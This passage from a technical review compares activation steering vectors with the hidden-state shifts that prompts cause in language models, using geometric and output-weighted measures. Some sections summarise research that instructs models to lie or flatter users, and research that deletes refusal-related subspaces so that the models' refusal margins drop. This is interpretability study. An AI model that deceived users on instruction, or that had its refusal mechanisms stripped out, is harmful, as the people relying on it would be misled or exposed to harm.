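The mean squared angle between a word's shift and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, depending on the model and layer, or a typical angle of 38° to 50°. If all the shifts had the same length, a constant vector would capture at least 63% of their squared length at the smaller angle and at least 42% at the larger one. Some of this common shift may come from differences in the words just before the target word, or in its position in the sentence, rather than from the change of topic.

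The residual left by a constant vector is partly predictable. In four models, the shifts of abstract words deviated more from the average direction than those of concrete words, with rank correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41. So at least some of the residual isn't noise, and a map that takes the unprompted state into account could in principle recover that part.

An earlier study by the same group suggests that linear maps can relate states that seem to have little in common. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) recorded how models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, the leading components for one task usually explained less than 20% of the variance in another, but canonical correlation analysis, which allows any linear map, typically gave correlations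 of 0.80 to 0.90. With nine numbers and five sentences per task, such correlations can be high by chance, so it would help to compare them with the correlations for shuffled numbers.

### Replacing a state with its mapped version

A map that explains the hidden states may not explain the output. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore ran the model on a new input under the first prompt, replaced the last token's state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. They compared the answers with those the model gave when they inserted the actual state from the second prompt instead. The first prompt remains in the context and the model can still attend to it, so this reference condition differs from running the second prompt.

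Keyword lists determined whether an answer addressed the attribute in the second question and whether it was correct. Translation alone changed behavior substantially, and each more flexible class of transformation brought the answers closer to the reference.

The paper's sample answers show what the extra flexibility adds. In one test, LLaVA-OneVision received the question "Are there people in this image?" and the maps were meant to make it answer "How many people are in this image?" instead. For seven images, these were the results at layer 22:

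| Image | No intervention | Translation | Rotation and uniform scaling | Affine | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | two | two | two | two |
| 12 | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | no | no | 0 | zero | zero |
| 15 | yes | five | five | five | five |
| 25 | yes | four | four | four | four |
| 29 | yes | two | two | 10 | 10 |
| 41 | yes | one | one | one | one |

Translation agrees with the actual state for four images, rotation for six and the affine map for all seven. Even a constant vector can produce "five" for one image and "four" for another. The vector doesn't contain those numbers, so the model must get them from the image, and the vector only has to make the model output them.

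Translation worked less well when the first question was "What is 2+2?". The model then answered "two" for six of the seven images. The task had changed from arithmetic to counting people, at least superficially, but the count no longer depended much on the image. Adding a rotation changed three of those answers to zero, zero and five, matching the answers given with the actual state. Translation did even worse in Qwen3-VL. For the question about whether there were people, it converted none of five sample answers into a plain count, while the affine map converted all five.

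A few chosen examples can't establish how often this happens, but they illustrate the difference between reproducing a prompt's behavior on average and reproducing it for each input. A constant vector can produce the kind of answer the prompt specifies, but whether the content is right seems to depend on how similar the two tasks already are.

The researchers also tested whether the mapped states were arranged like the states under the second prompt, with items grouped by the attribute in question. Affine maps were the first to come close, and the nonlinear network did slightly better. Like centered kernel alignment, this test is unaffected by translation and uniformly scaled rotation, so neither of those maps could have succeeded. The result therefore favors affine maps over axis scaling, but it doesn't show how well a translation works, for which the behavioral scores are a fairer comparison.

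The study's implications for steering are limited in several ways. It compares one prompt with another, and the irrelevant questions are only a rough substitute for having no prompt. It changes one token at one layer, whereas steering usually acts on every generated token. The prompts are all single questions, and the tasks have short answers that a keyword list can check. A persona or style instruction that has to last for several paragraphs might need a different kind of map.

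### Prompts that reverse a direction

Instructions to lie are a clear example of prompts that change a model's activations in a way no translation can. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave models true and false statements with either an instruction to be honest or one of 156 differently worded instructions to lie. At each layer and in each condition, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones.

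In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two resulting directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, diverged from about layer 9, and were almost opposite in the late layers. The same happened with instructions to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and with the left-to-right direction when the model had to describe a scene from another person's position.

Adding a constant vector moves the averages for true and false statements equally, so their difference stays the same and the cosine between the steered and unsteered directions is always 1 at the steered layer. A rotation or an affine map can reverse the direction, but only if it is fitted to unprompted and prompted states paired by statement. MiMiC doesn't use such pairs. If true and false statements swap positions, the overall mean and covariance don't change, so MiMiC would leave the states as they are.

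Late in the network, some of the reversal may reflect the model preparing the opposite answer. An intervention by Yang and colleagues gives some insight into earlier layers. In the honest run, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those heads' average outputs from the lying run. A handful of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect on the answers, and as the researchers replaced more heads, the direction separating true from false also rotated. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers infer that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation produces the lie.

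Those average outputs don't depend on whether the statement is true. Inserting them differs slightly from adding a steering vector, because it also removes the heads' original outputs. But the experiment suggests that a nearly constant change in the middle layers can become a rotation in later ones. So when a rotation is found at one layer, adding a constant vector a few layers earlier might still have the same effect.

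## When the measures disagree

In the example with four queries, the prompt shifts two states by (3, 4, 0, 0) and two by (3, −4, 0, 0), and steering adds 3e₁ to all of them. The measures give very different values for this one steering vector:

| Measure | Value | What the value describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of e₁ with the mean shift | 1.0 | whether steering points the same way as the average shift |
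| Average cosine over queries | 0.6 | how well its direction fits a single query's shift |
| Captured share, constant or free | 0.36 | how much of the squared distance to the prompted states it removes |
| Angle to the prompt subspace, rank one | 90° | whether it lies along the direction with the most squared length |
| Angle to the prompt subspace, rank two | 0° | whether it lies anywhere in the plane of the shifts |
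| CKA, unprompted and prompted states | 0.17 | whether the prompt keeps similar queries similar |

All of these values are correct, and some are more informative in combination. Together, the cosine of 1.0 and the share of 0.36 mean that no constant vector can capture more than the 36% that e₁ captures. The low CKA is consistent with this, since it also rules out an identical shift for every query.

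### Four other patterns

The table shows four more cases, the first three with a single steering vector and the last with a steering subspace. The constant share is calculated at the best steering strength, and the angles are measured to the full prompt subspace, without centering.

| Case | Cosine with mean shift | Constant share | Free share | Principal angles | CKA, unprompted and prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
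| Prompt adds (0, 5, 0, 0) to every state, steering with e₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90° | 1 |
| Shifts as in the example, steering with −e₁ | −1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0° | 0.17 |
| Shifts as in the example, steering with e₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0° | 0.17 |
| Shifts (10, ±1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, ±1, 0), steering with e₂, e₃ and e₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0°, 0°, 90° | 0.93 |

**A cosine of 0 with a CKA of 1** can mean that the prompt acts like a constant vector other than the steering direction. CKA alone can't establish this, because a rotation also leaves it at 1. If a prompt swapped the third and fourth entries of the unprompted states in the example, CKA would be 1 and the mean shift would be zero. The ceiling is 1 for the constant shift and 0 for the swap, so it distinguishes the two cases. If e₁ still produces the prompted behavior, its effects and those of the prompt's vector may converge. Comparing the shifts the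 two vectors cause a few layers later would test this.

A cosine of −1 with an angle of 0° is most likely caused by a sign error, for example from subtracting the two groups of examples in the wrong order. Neither share shows the error at the best strength, but at a fixed strength of +3 the share is −1.08, so steering has more than doubled the squared distance to the prompted states. Steering with both +v and −v at a small strength would test this. If only −v produces the behavior, the sign was wrong. If +v produces it, the prompt must produce it some other way, at least at this layer.

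When the cosine is 0 but the free share is 0.64, the prompt moves some queries one way along e₂ and others the opposite way. The shift could really depend on the query, as it might with an instruction to disagree with the user, or e₂ could be a direction in which hidden states vary a lot under any prompt. Computing the same share for an unrelated prompt would help separate these explanations. If the dependence is real, the next test is whether the unprompted state predicts the sign of each projection.

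Queries with similar shifts may not respond similarly to steering, either. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) recorded, for each test sample, the steering strength at which a concept first appeared in the output. Across pairs of samples, the cosine between their difference vectors had a correlation of only −0.034 with the gap between their steering strengths.

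The steering subspace shares two of its three directions with the prompt subspace, for an overlap of 0.67, but it captures only 1% of the shift's squared length because nearly all of the shift lies along e₁. Dropping e₄, the unshared direction, from the steering subspace would raise the overlap to 1.0 and leave the captured share at 1%. The steering vectors may be missing the prompt's main effect, or the shift along e₁ may be unrelated to the behavior and come only from having extra text before the query. In the second case, an unrelated prompt of the same length would cause a similar shift along e₁.

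### Which measures constrain one another

For one steering vector, three of the quantities always come in the same order:

constant share ≤ free share ≤ cos² θ

Here θ is the angle between the steering vector and the full prompt subspace. All the shifts lie in that subspace, so only the part of the steering vector inside it can contribute to their projections onto the vector. With several steering vectors, the smallest principal angle replaces θ. If that angle is 80°, steering can't capture more than 3% of the shifts' squared length, whatever the steering strengths. A small angle doesn't guarantee that steering captures much, as the last case in the table shows. The bound also fails for a truncated subspace. In the original example, e₁ is at 90° to the rank-one prompt subspace but still captures 36% of the squared length.

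The average cosine over queries has a fixed relation to the other measures only when the shifts have equal lengths. The constant share is then exactly the square of the average cosine (0.6² = 0.36). This relation doesn't hold in general when the lengths differ. Suppose nine shifts are (1, 0, 0, 0) and a tenth is (0, 100, 0, 0). The average cosine with e₁ is 0.9, but the cosine with the mean shift is 0.09 and the free share is 0.0009.

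CKA and the cosine with the mean shift are logically independent, because adding one constant vector to all the shifts can give that cosine any value without changing CKA. The only implication is that if the ceiling is 1, CKA must also be 1, since every query then has the same shift.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) jointly optimized pairs of similarity scores, including CKA and Procrustes, to find which combinations are possible. A high Procrustes score forced a high CKA, but not the reverse. The reverse implication in *Contravariance Theory*, which also covers ridge regression, holds only when CKA is close enough to 1, with the threshold depending on the number of dimensions.

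For example, suppose the unprompted states have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of a hundred others. The prompt preserves the variation along the first direction and replaces the rest with unrelated variation of the same size. With many queries, CKA is 0.99, but Procrustes similarity is 0.5 because half the total variance no longer matches.

Different measures often agree when the differences between representations are large. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied representational similarity analysis, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity to the same representations and found the same coarse ordering with all three. Without the control representations, the measures agreed much less on the remaining sixteen, which were harder to tell apart.

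The paper also points out that rank correlations over a few conditions can take only certain values. If there are no ties, the correlation between two tables of pairwise distances changes in steps of 0.012 with five conditions and 0.057 with four. Any difference between two models is therefore at least one step, and a difference of one step may mean very little.

### Instructions and examples that lead to the same answers

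Two prompts can produce the same behavior but different activations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of specifying a task, such as naming a country's capital. One prompt gives ten worked examples and the other gives a short instruction. Across about 50 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 84.6% of questions correctly with examples and 85.1% with the five best instructions for each task.

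To compare the internal effects, they used function vectors, which are steering vectors computed from the outputs of attention heads. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over prompts that led to correct answers. They then inserted this average into an uninformative prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. When they tested examples, the uninformative prompt contained examples with shuffled answers. When they tested instructions, it contained random tokens, ordinary text or an instruction for another task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects.

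Adding the vectors from instructions a third of the way through the model raised accuracy without any instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But most of the attention heads behind these vectors differed from those behind the vectors from examples. The two sets of 20 heads shared seven in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Both overlaps are at least ten times what chance would give, which is less than one head on average.

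Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors carry complementary information. Their control weakens this argument, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases. Part of the gain therefore comes from a stronger intervention, although the control did worse when they chose the best layers.

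There was also an asymmetry between mixed vectors, which were built by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs under the other. Selecting heads with instructions and averaging their outputs under examples generally worked better than the reverse, which would be surprising if the model used one common mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

Still, two function vectors built from mostly different heads can have a high cosine, because all heads add their outputs to the same residual stream and different heads can contribute to the same direction. The cosine between the complete vectors would be more relevant for steering than the overlap between heads.

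The overlap also depends on how the heads are chosen. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads whose outputs describe the task when translated into vocabulary tokens, such as "cities" for a question about capitals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads over 17 tasks.

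They also inserted the heads' average outputs into prompts that didn't specify the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task did not. This is good evidence for a shared component. The 73% is harder to compare with Davidson and colleagues' figures, because the method selects heads by what they represent, and both prompts specify the same task. A head also qualified if just one of its top ten tokens matched a list of task words in 10% of prompts.

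*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the two kinds of selection. It uses representational similarity analysis to find heads whose outputs group prompts by concept, whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. These heads barely overlap with the ones that cause the task behavior. So both results can be right, because a model may represent the task similarly under both prompts and still rely on largely different heads to carry it out.

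### Steering vectors unlike the prompt's shift

Steering vectors can also point in very different directions and still work about equally well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors from seven types of training prompt. All seven had a positive net effect and none clearly outperformed the others, even though Braun found cosines as low as 0.07 between vectors from different prompt types.

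Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied a case where they knew which directions the model used. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a sequence of moves and write the state after each move. Changing the hidden state at a written token within a 16-dimensional subspace made the model apply the next move to the altered value in 80% of cases. A function vector for the same task produced the target state in 64% of held-out cases.

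The two changes to the hidden state had a median cosine of only 0.25, and between 5.7% and 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace. That is well above the 0.4% or so expected for a random vector, but most of the function vector still lay outside the subspace.

A further experiment compared steering with the shift that a prompt causes. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense and Llama had to translate English into Spanish, each from a prompt with shuffled examples. The researchers replaced the last token's state at one layer with its state under the correct examples. This reproduces the prompt-induced shift exactly, so the captured share at that token and layer is 1.

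For comparison, they made the same replacement at that layer and all later layers, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer increased.

| Change at one layer | Qwen, relative to reference | Llama, relative to reference |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the length of the prompt's shift | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

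At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the median prompt-induced shift in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. For a shift of median length, the captured share would be below −5,700 in Qwen and below −620 in Llama, even if the vector pointed in exactly the right direction. Yet the full-strength vectors worked, while a change with a perfect captured share did almost nothing.

The replacement probably failed because later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples in the context. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the result shows what can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

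Direction mattered much more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, three vectors built from prompts or from another task scored 0.61 to 0.67, slightly better than the function vector for the task. A random vector scored 0.18.

When a model is steered at several layers, the vector at one layer is only part of the shift there. For this setting, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend keeping the prompt in place and replacing its effect at just one layer if the aim is to understand what the prompt does there.

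### Can behavior identify a steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that observing behavior can never single out one steering vector. For small changes, the effect of adding a·v to a hidden state is approximately

change in output ≈ a·Jv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the hidden state. If some vector v₀ has Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀.

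In the example, suppose the output doesn't depend on the fourth entry. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 0, −2) then produce identical outputs, although their cosine is −0.6. So a low or even negative cosine with the mean shift would be weak evidence of whether steering reproduces the behavior.

The argument is sound if such a v₀ exists, but the paper's assumptions don't guarantee one. They require the network to be differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts to be varied enough to distinguish different levels of the trait, and steering to have some effect. With about 50,000 output scores and 4,000 entries in the hidden state, J could have full rank, in which case only the zero vector has no effect.

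Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the effective rank to be much lower. This is plausible, but a low effective rank implies directions with little effect rather than none. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so the same v₀ would have to work for all of them. The approximation also may not hold at the strengths people use for steering.

A second argument in the paper is that changing the coordinates of the hidden states, and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate, changes the steering vector but not the output. As the paper acknowledges, this isn't possible in a model with fixed weights, so the argument doesn't directly apply to comparing a prompt with steering in one model.

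The experiments are less convincing than the argument. Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for formality, politeness and humor in two models, added random orthogonal vectors to them, and scored the generated texts by their wording. The scores differed by only 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations on average. But the random vectors alone had 96% to 101% of the original vectors' effect. If they lay in directions that don't affect the output, they should have had no effect. The result would make more sense if none of the vectors changed the scores much.

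They had also expected the scores under the original and altered vectors to correlate strongly, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. When they repeated the test in four kinds of context, all 24 differences exceeded 0.2, the threshold below which they counted an effect as negligible.

A check on the output scores has a similar problem. Adding a random orthogonal vector to v changed the scores 0.49 to 0.90 times as much as replacing v with a random vector. A ratio below 1 is expected even without equivalence, because replacing v also removes v's own effect. If the effects are linear and unrelated, a ratio of 0.71 means that v changes the scores as much as a random vector does.

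No published reply seems to address the argument directly. A workshop version of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists statistical independence and sparsity among the structural assumptions it covers.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that, under additional assumptions, one can recover steering vectors for individual concepts up to order and scale. Recovering them only up to a linear mixture isn't enough, because each vector could then change every concept. This is consistent with Venkatesh and Kurapath, since the method learns from shifts in hidden states rather than from behavior alone.

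Training vectors to be orthogonal tests more directly whether different directions can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues' eighth orthogonal set still recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. But in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, accuracy fell with each of three orthogonal vectors trained at the same layer.

Even if the successful vectors are orthogonal, they could all depend on a single shared direction. The squared cosines of orthogonal vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so eight such vectors can each have a cosine of 0.35 with that direction. Each would then need to be almost three times as long as a perfectly aligned vector to move the state equally far in that direction. Reporting the lengths of equally effective vectors alongside their cosines would help distinguish one shared direction from several separate ones.

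## Weighting a comparison by its effect on the output

Concluding from similar geometry that steering does what a prompt does takes four steps:

1. By some measure, steering changes the hidden states much as the prompt does.
2. The steered states therefore lie close to the prompted states.
3. Hidden states that lie close together produce similar next-token probabilities.
4. Similar probabilities at each token add up to the same behavior over a whole answer.

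A high captured share means that the steered states are close to the prompted ones, but a high cosine, a small principal angle or a high CKA doesn't, because these measures leave out length or constant shifts. Even close states can lead to different outputs, since two runs continue different texts as soon as one token differs.

The third step is partly right. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves that at the last layer, the distance between two next-token distributions is at most a constant times the distance between the hidden states. Steering that brings the hidden states very close to the prompted ones must therefore almost reproduce the output. But the constant has to cover the most sensitive direction, so the guarantee is weak at larger distances, and states that are far apart can still give the same output. Steering usually leaves much of the prompt's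 shift uncovered, and how much this changes the output depends on which directions the uncovered part lies in. The measures so far miss this because they count all directions equally.

### Three linear readouts

In the example with four queries, steering with 3e₁ misses the prompted states by 4 or −4 along e₂. Suppose the rest of the model is a single linear readout, which takes the dot product of the hidden state with a vector u to give the log-odds of a formal answer (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a formal answer to that of an informal one). For the three readouts below, the unprompted log-odds are 0 for every query, so a formal answer has a 50% probability.

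| Readout u | Change from the prompt | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| e₂ | 4, 4, −4, −4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| e₁ + e₂ | 7, 7, −1, −1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

If the model's output depends only on the activation's component along e₁, steering reproduces the prompt's effect exactly for every query, although it captures only 36% of the shift. If the output depends only on the component along e₂, steering reproduces none of the effect. If it depends only on the component along e₁ + e₂, steering matches the prompt's average effect but not its effect on any individual query.

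The average change is correct in all three rows because steering here adds the mean shift m, and the average of u · dᵢ is u · m for any u. Adding the mean shift therefore always reproduces a prompt's average effect on a linear readout. The spread of the shifts affects only how closely steering matches the prompt on individual queries.

A prompt and a steering vector can produce the same average log-odds but different rates of behavior. With the readout e₁ + e₂, the prompt makes a formal answer 99.9% likely for two queries and 27% likely for the other two, an average of 63%. Steering gives the same average log-odds but makes a formal answer 95% likely for all four. Raising the log-odds by only 0.55 would match the prompt's 63%, so the vector is much too strong when judged by the number of formal answers.

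### An output-weighted captured share

The captured share becomes output-weighted if one replaces squared length with the squared change in a readout:

output-weighted share = 1 − average (u · dᵢ − a u · v)² / average (u · dᵢ)²

For the three readouts, this gives 1, 0 and 0.36. The last value equals the ordinary share because e₁ + e₂ weights the two directions equally. A readout of 2e₁ + e₂ would give 0.69, and e₁ + 2e₂ would give 0.12.

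If the readout direction u is random, with all directions equally likely, the average of (u · x)² is proportional to |x|². The ordinary share therefore describes steering for a readout we know nothing about. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) similarly prove that CKA and canonical correlation analysis measure how well the best linear readouts from two sets of states agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. Such an average makes sense for comparing two networks in general, but a particular behavior may depend on only a few readouts.

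Weighting by a single readout u makes the comparison too insensitive to the direction of the steering vector v. Any v for which u · v isn't zero can produce the right average change at some strength. Steering with e₂ at strength 3 raises the readout e₁ + e₂ by 3 for every query, exactly as steering with e₁ does. Its output-weighted share is 0.36, but its ordinary share is −0.36 and its cosine with the mean shift is 0. For the readout e₁, the vector (3, 0, 300, 0) would get a perfect score regardless of how its third component affected the rest of the text.

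To include such side effects, one can weight by the whole next-token distribution. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the approximation for a small change x in a hidden state:

KL ≈ ½ xᵀGx, with G = JᵀHJ

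J contains the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the state at the steered layer. H is the covariance of the vocabulary's output vectors, weighted by the model's current token probabilities. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the final state. If the output vectors of all likely tokens have the same component along some direction, moving the final state in that direction changes their logits equally and leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. The output is highly sensitive to movement along directions in which these vectors differ.

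Replacing |x|² with xᵀGx in the captured share gives an output-weighted share for all tokens at once, and the same substitution works for the cosine. In *FishBack*'s (2026) terms, ordinary additive steering replaces G with the identity, as if the output were equally sensitive to all directions.

KL divergence and log-odds can rank the same steering vectors differently. With two possible answers, the divergence for a small change in log-odds is about ½p(1 − p) times the square of that change, where p is the probability of one answer. The same change produces about 25 times as much divergence at a probability of 50% as at 99%. If a prompt mostly makes the model more certain of answers it would have given anyway, its effect measured by KL divergence is small.

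G also differs from query to query, so the mean shift is not always the best constant vector. Suppose the output weight on e₂ is three times as high for queries 1 and 2 as for queries 3 and 4, with no interaction between directions. The second entry of the best constant vector is then (3 × 4 − 1 × 4)/4 = 2, which makes the vector (3, 2, 0, 0) instead of the mean shift (3, 0, 0, 0).

### Large steps and later layers

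A gradient is accurate only for small steps, partly because the final conversion of logits into probabilities is nonlinear. Starting from even odds, the quadratic formula overstates the KL divergence by 4% for a change of 1 in log-odds. For a change of 7, like that of query 1 under the third readout, it gives 6.1, while the true value is 2.8.

Later layers can cause worse errors. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs max(0, x₂ − 2), where x₂ is the second entry of the hidden state. All the unprompted states have x₂ = 0, where the unit's gradient is zero, so gradient weighting gives e₂ no weight. But the prompt raises x₂ to 4 for queries 1 and 2, which raises the unit's output from 0 to 2.

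One remedy is to add up the sensitivity along the line from one state to the other. According to *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, this gives an upper bound on the distance between the two output distributions when the states are at the last layer. Running the model on both states and comparing the outputs is simpler and also accounts for the effect of later layers. This may be the only option for steering, because an effective steering vector can be far longer than the prompt's shift, as in the experiments by Shih and colleagues.

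The nonlinearity that makes gradient weighting unreliable may also allow a constant vector to work. With a linear readout, a constant vector changes the log-odds by the same amount for every query, so it cannot produce changes of 7, 7, −1 and −1. With nonlinear layers between the vector and the readout, the same vector can change the log-odds by different amounts for different queries.

This may be why the fixed vectors that Cai and colleagues trained worked less well near the output, with few layers left after them. Low-rank weight updates, whose effect depends on the input, worked at every depth.

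Letting the strength of the vector vary from token to token, while keeping one direction per layer, improved results at all four late layers tested. A control with as many parameters but a constant strength did not improve them. Near the output, the learned strengths were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the vector was in effect on for some tokens and off for others.

### Steering vectors outside the high-variance directions

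Cai and colleagues also use output weighting to analyze when a constant vector can replace training. For each context, they define a target, Δ, as the change in hidden state that would best reproduce the trained model's logits according to the gradients. If G is the same for all contexts, the best constant vector is the average target μ, and it recovers the share

ρ = μᵀGμ / average ΔᵀGΔ

This is the ceiling on the constant share, with output-weighted lengths in place of ordinary ones.

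They then divide each target into a part inside the high-variance subspace of the hidden states and a part outside it. Under several further assumptions, including that the two parts don't interact in G, they prove

ρ ≥ κ / ((1 + η)(1 + ε))

Here ε is the ratio of the output-weighted squared length inside the subspace to that outside it. The number η measures how far the outside parts deviate from one shared direction. The number κ measures how constant the strength is along that direction, and equals 1 if the strength never changes. Suppose e₂ is the high-variance direction in the four-query example and the output weights all directions equally. Then κ = 1, η = 0 and ε = 16/9, so the bound is 0.36, which equals the ceiling.

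A second bound relates the output-weighted ratio to one in ordinary lengths:

output-weighted ratio ≤ (g_P / g_Q) × ordinary ratio

The numerator g_P is the highest output sensitivity per unit of squared length inside the high-variance subspace, and g_Q is the lowest among the outside directions that the targets span. If 1.5% of the squared length lies inside the subspace but the sensitivity there is up to 100 times as high as outside it, the inside part could account for up to 60% of the output-weighted total. The bound becomes useless if the targets span even one outside direction that barely affects the output.

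This affects how to interpret the finding that only 1% to 2% of the trained vectors' squared length lay in the leading tenth of the hidden states' components. The figure held across four science topics and nine successive orthogonal vectors. It could be read as evidence that ε is small, and so that a constant vector should do well.

Cai and colleagues warn against this inference because variance doesn't measure sensitivity and the steering vector can differ from the targets. Their counterexample is the four-query example with different numbers. If the targets are (c, 1) and (−c, 1), the best constant vector is (0, 1), which has no component along the first direction, even when c is large and nearly all of each target lies along that direction.

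They have better evidence about the shifts themselves, which they measured token by token during training. In stable periods, the share of squared length in the leading tenth stayed well below 10%. It began to rise before scores fell, and rose further as training collapsed. Removing the corresponding part of the gradients kept training stable, while removing a random, middle or low-variance part didn't help. So the high-variance directions may well have a large but unhelpful effect on the output. In that case, g_P would be high and the second bound would give little information.

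Vectors trained to reproduce outputs are already partly weighted by their effect on the output, so cosines between them may be more informative. Cai and colleagues trained a set of vectors for each of four science topics and compared six of the twelve possible transfers from one topic to another. The more closely the vectors for two topics aligned, the more of the gain carried over (R² = 0.91). Six transfers is a small sample, and alignment is symmetric, so it can't explain any difference between transfer from physics to chemistry and transfer in the other direction.

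### Overlap and side effects between behaviors

Sharma and colleagues tested directly whether subspace overlap predicts an effect on the output. In six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they examined whether removing the subspace for one behavior changed another. They didn't compare a prompt with steering.

Their main dataset has five categories of requests that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy, with 100 requests in each. The researchers paired each request with two instructions, one to comply and one to follow safety policies strictly. They subtracted the last token's hidden state under one instruction from that under the other, so their data are prompt-induced shifts. They used a third, neutral instruction to measure the decision margin, which is the log-probability of the word REFUSE minus that of COMPLY.

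All five categories involve the same decision, which could make their subspaces look alike. So the researchers pooled the shifts, found the two principal components that correlated most with the margin, and called their span the decision subspace. They removed these two directions from each category's centered shifts, took the two leading directions of what remained, and computed the overlap between categories.

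The intervention deleted a category's two-dimensional subspace from the hidden states, and the change in margin was recorded on held-out requests from every category. Deleting random subspaces of the same size had effects 147 to 319 times smaller. Deleting a category's subspace rarely affected only that category. In the three smaller models, the largest effect on another category was on average at least as large as the effect on the category itself.

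Overlap predicted the size of these effects only weakly. Over the last 12 layers, the correlation was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap explained between 3% and 18% of the variance. In the larger models, it was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap indicates which behaviors can affect one another, but doesn't reliably predict how much they do. Overlap doesn't always indicate which behaviors can interact, either, because some pairs with low overlap had strong effects.

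The overlap between two subspaces is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why deleting one affects the other's margin more than the reverse. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the subspace for policy violations lowered the refusal margin for harmful requests by 6.71, but deleting the subspace for harmful requests lowered the margin for policy violations by only 0.21. In the same model, the subspaces for mathematics and science in a second dataset, on sycophancy, had an overlap of 0.84. Deleting the mathematics subspace lowered the margin for science by 3.15, while deleting the science subspace raised the margin for mathematics by 0.25.

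The researchers therefore also measured the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace. This angle provides a rough form of output weighting because it measures how close the category's subspace lies to directions that vary with the decision. Strong side effects occurred mainly where overlap was high and this angle was small. In Gemma and Llama, overlap helped predict the effect for subspaces close to the decision subspace, but hardly at all for distant ones. This pattern was much weaker in Mistral.

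The individual numbers are less consistent than this summary suggests. The table gives results at the eighth layer from the output, showing the smaller of the two angles and how deleting each subspace affects its own category.

| Subspace deleted | Gemma-2-9B: angle | Change in margin | Mistral-7B: angle | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37° | +3.84 | 72° | −1.48 |
| Against policy | 49° | −8.17 | 65° | −16.20 |
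| Harmful | 57° | −0.47 | 73° | −0.15 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75° | −7.86 | 35° | −0.57 |
| Sexual | 80° | +0.98 | 56° | −17.27 |

Smaller angles tend to go with larger changes, with rank correlations of 0.3 and 0.4, but five categories are too few to establish much. In Mistral, the subspace closest to the decision had almost no effect. In several of the larger models, larger angles reportedly went with stronger effects, which contradicts the paper's main conclusion. So closeness to the decision seems to add information, but not consistently across models.

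This may be partly because the decision subspace comes from correlations, and a component can vary with the margin even if later layers don't use it. The gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden state would be a more direct weight, at least for small changes.

Another result supports output weighting more clearly. When the researchers removed more decision-related directions before computing overlap, its correlation with the effects fell. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.54 after they removed one direction, 0.43 after two, 0.32 after three and 0.02 after four. The deletions themselves were identical in each case, so only the overlap measure had changed. Much of its predictive power in this model must have come from directions related to the decision. (In Mistral, the correlation also fell to about zero, but in Gemma, it was low throughout.)

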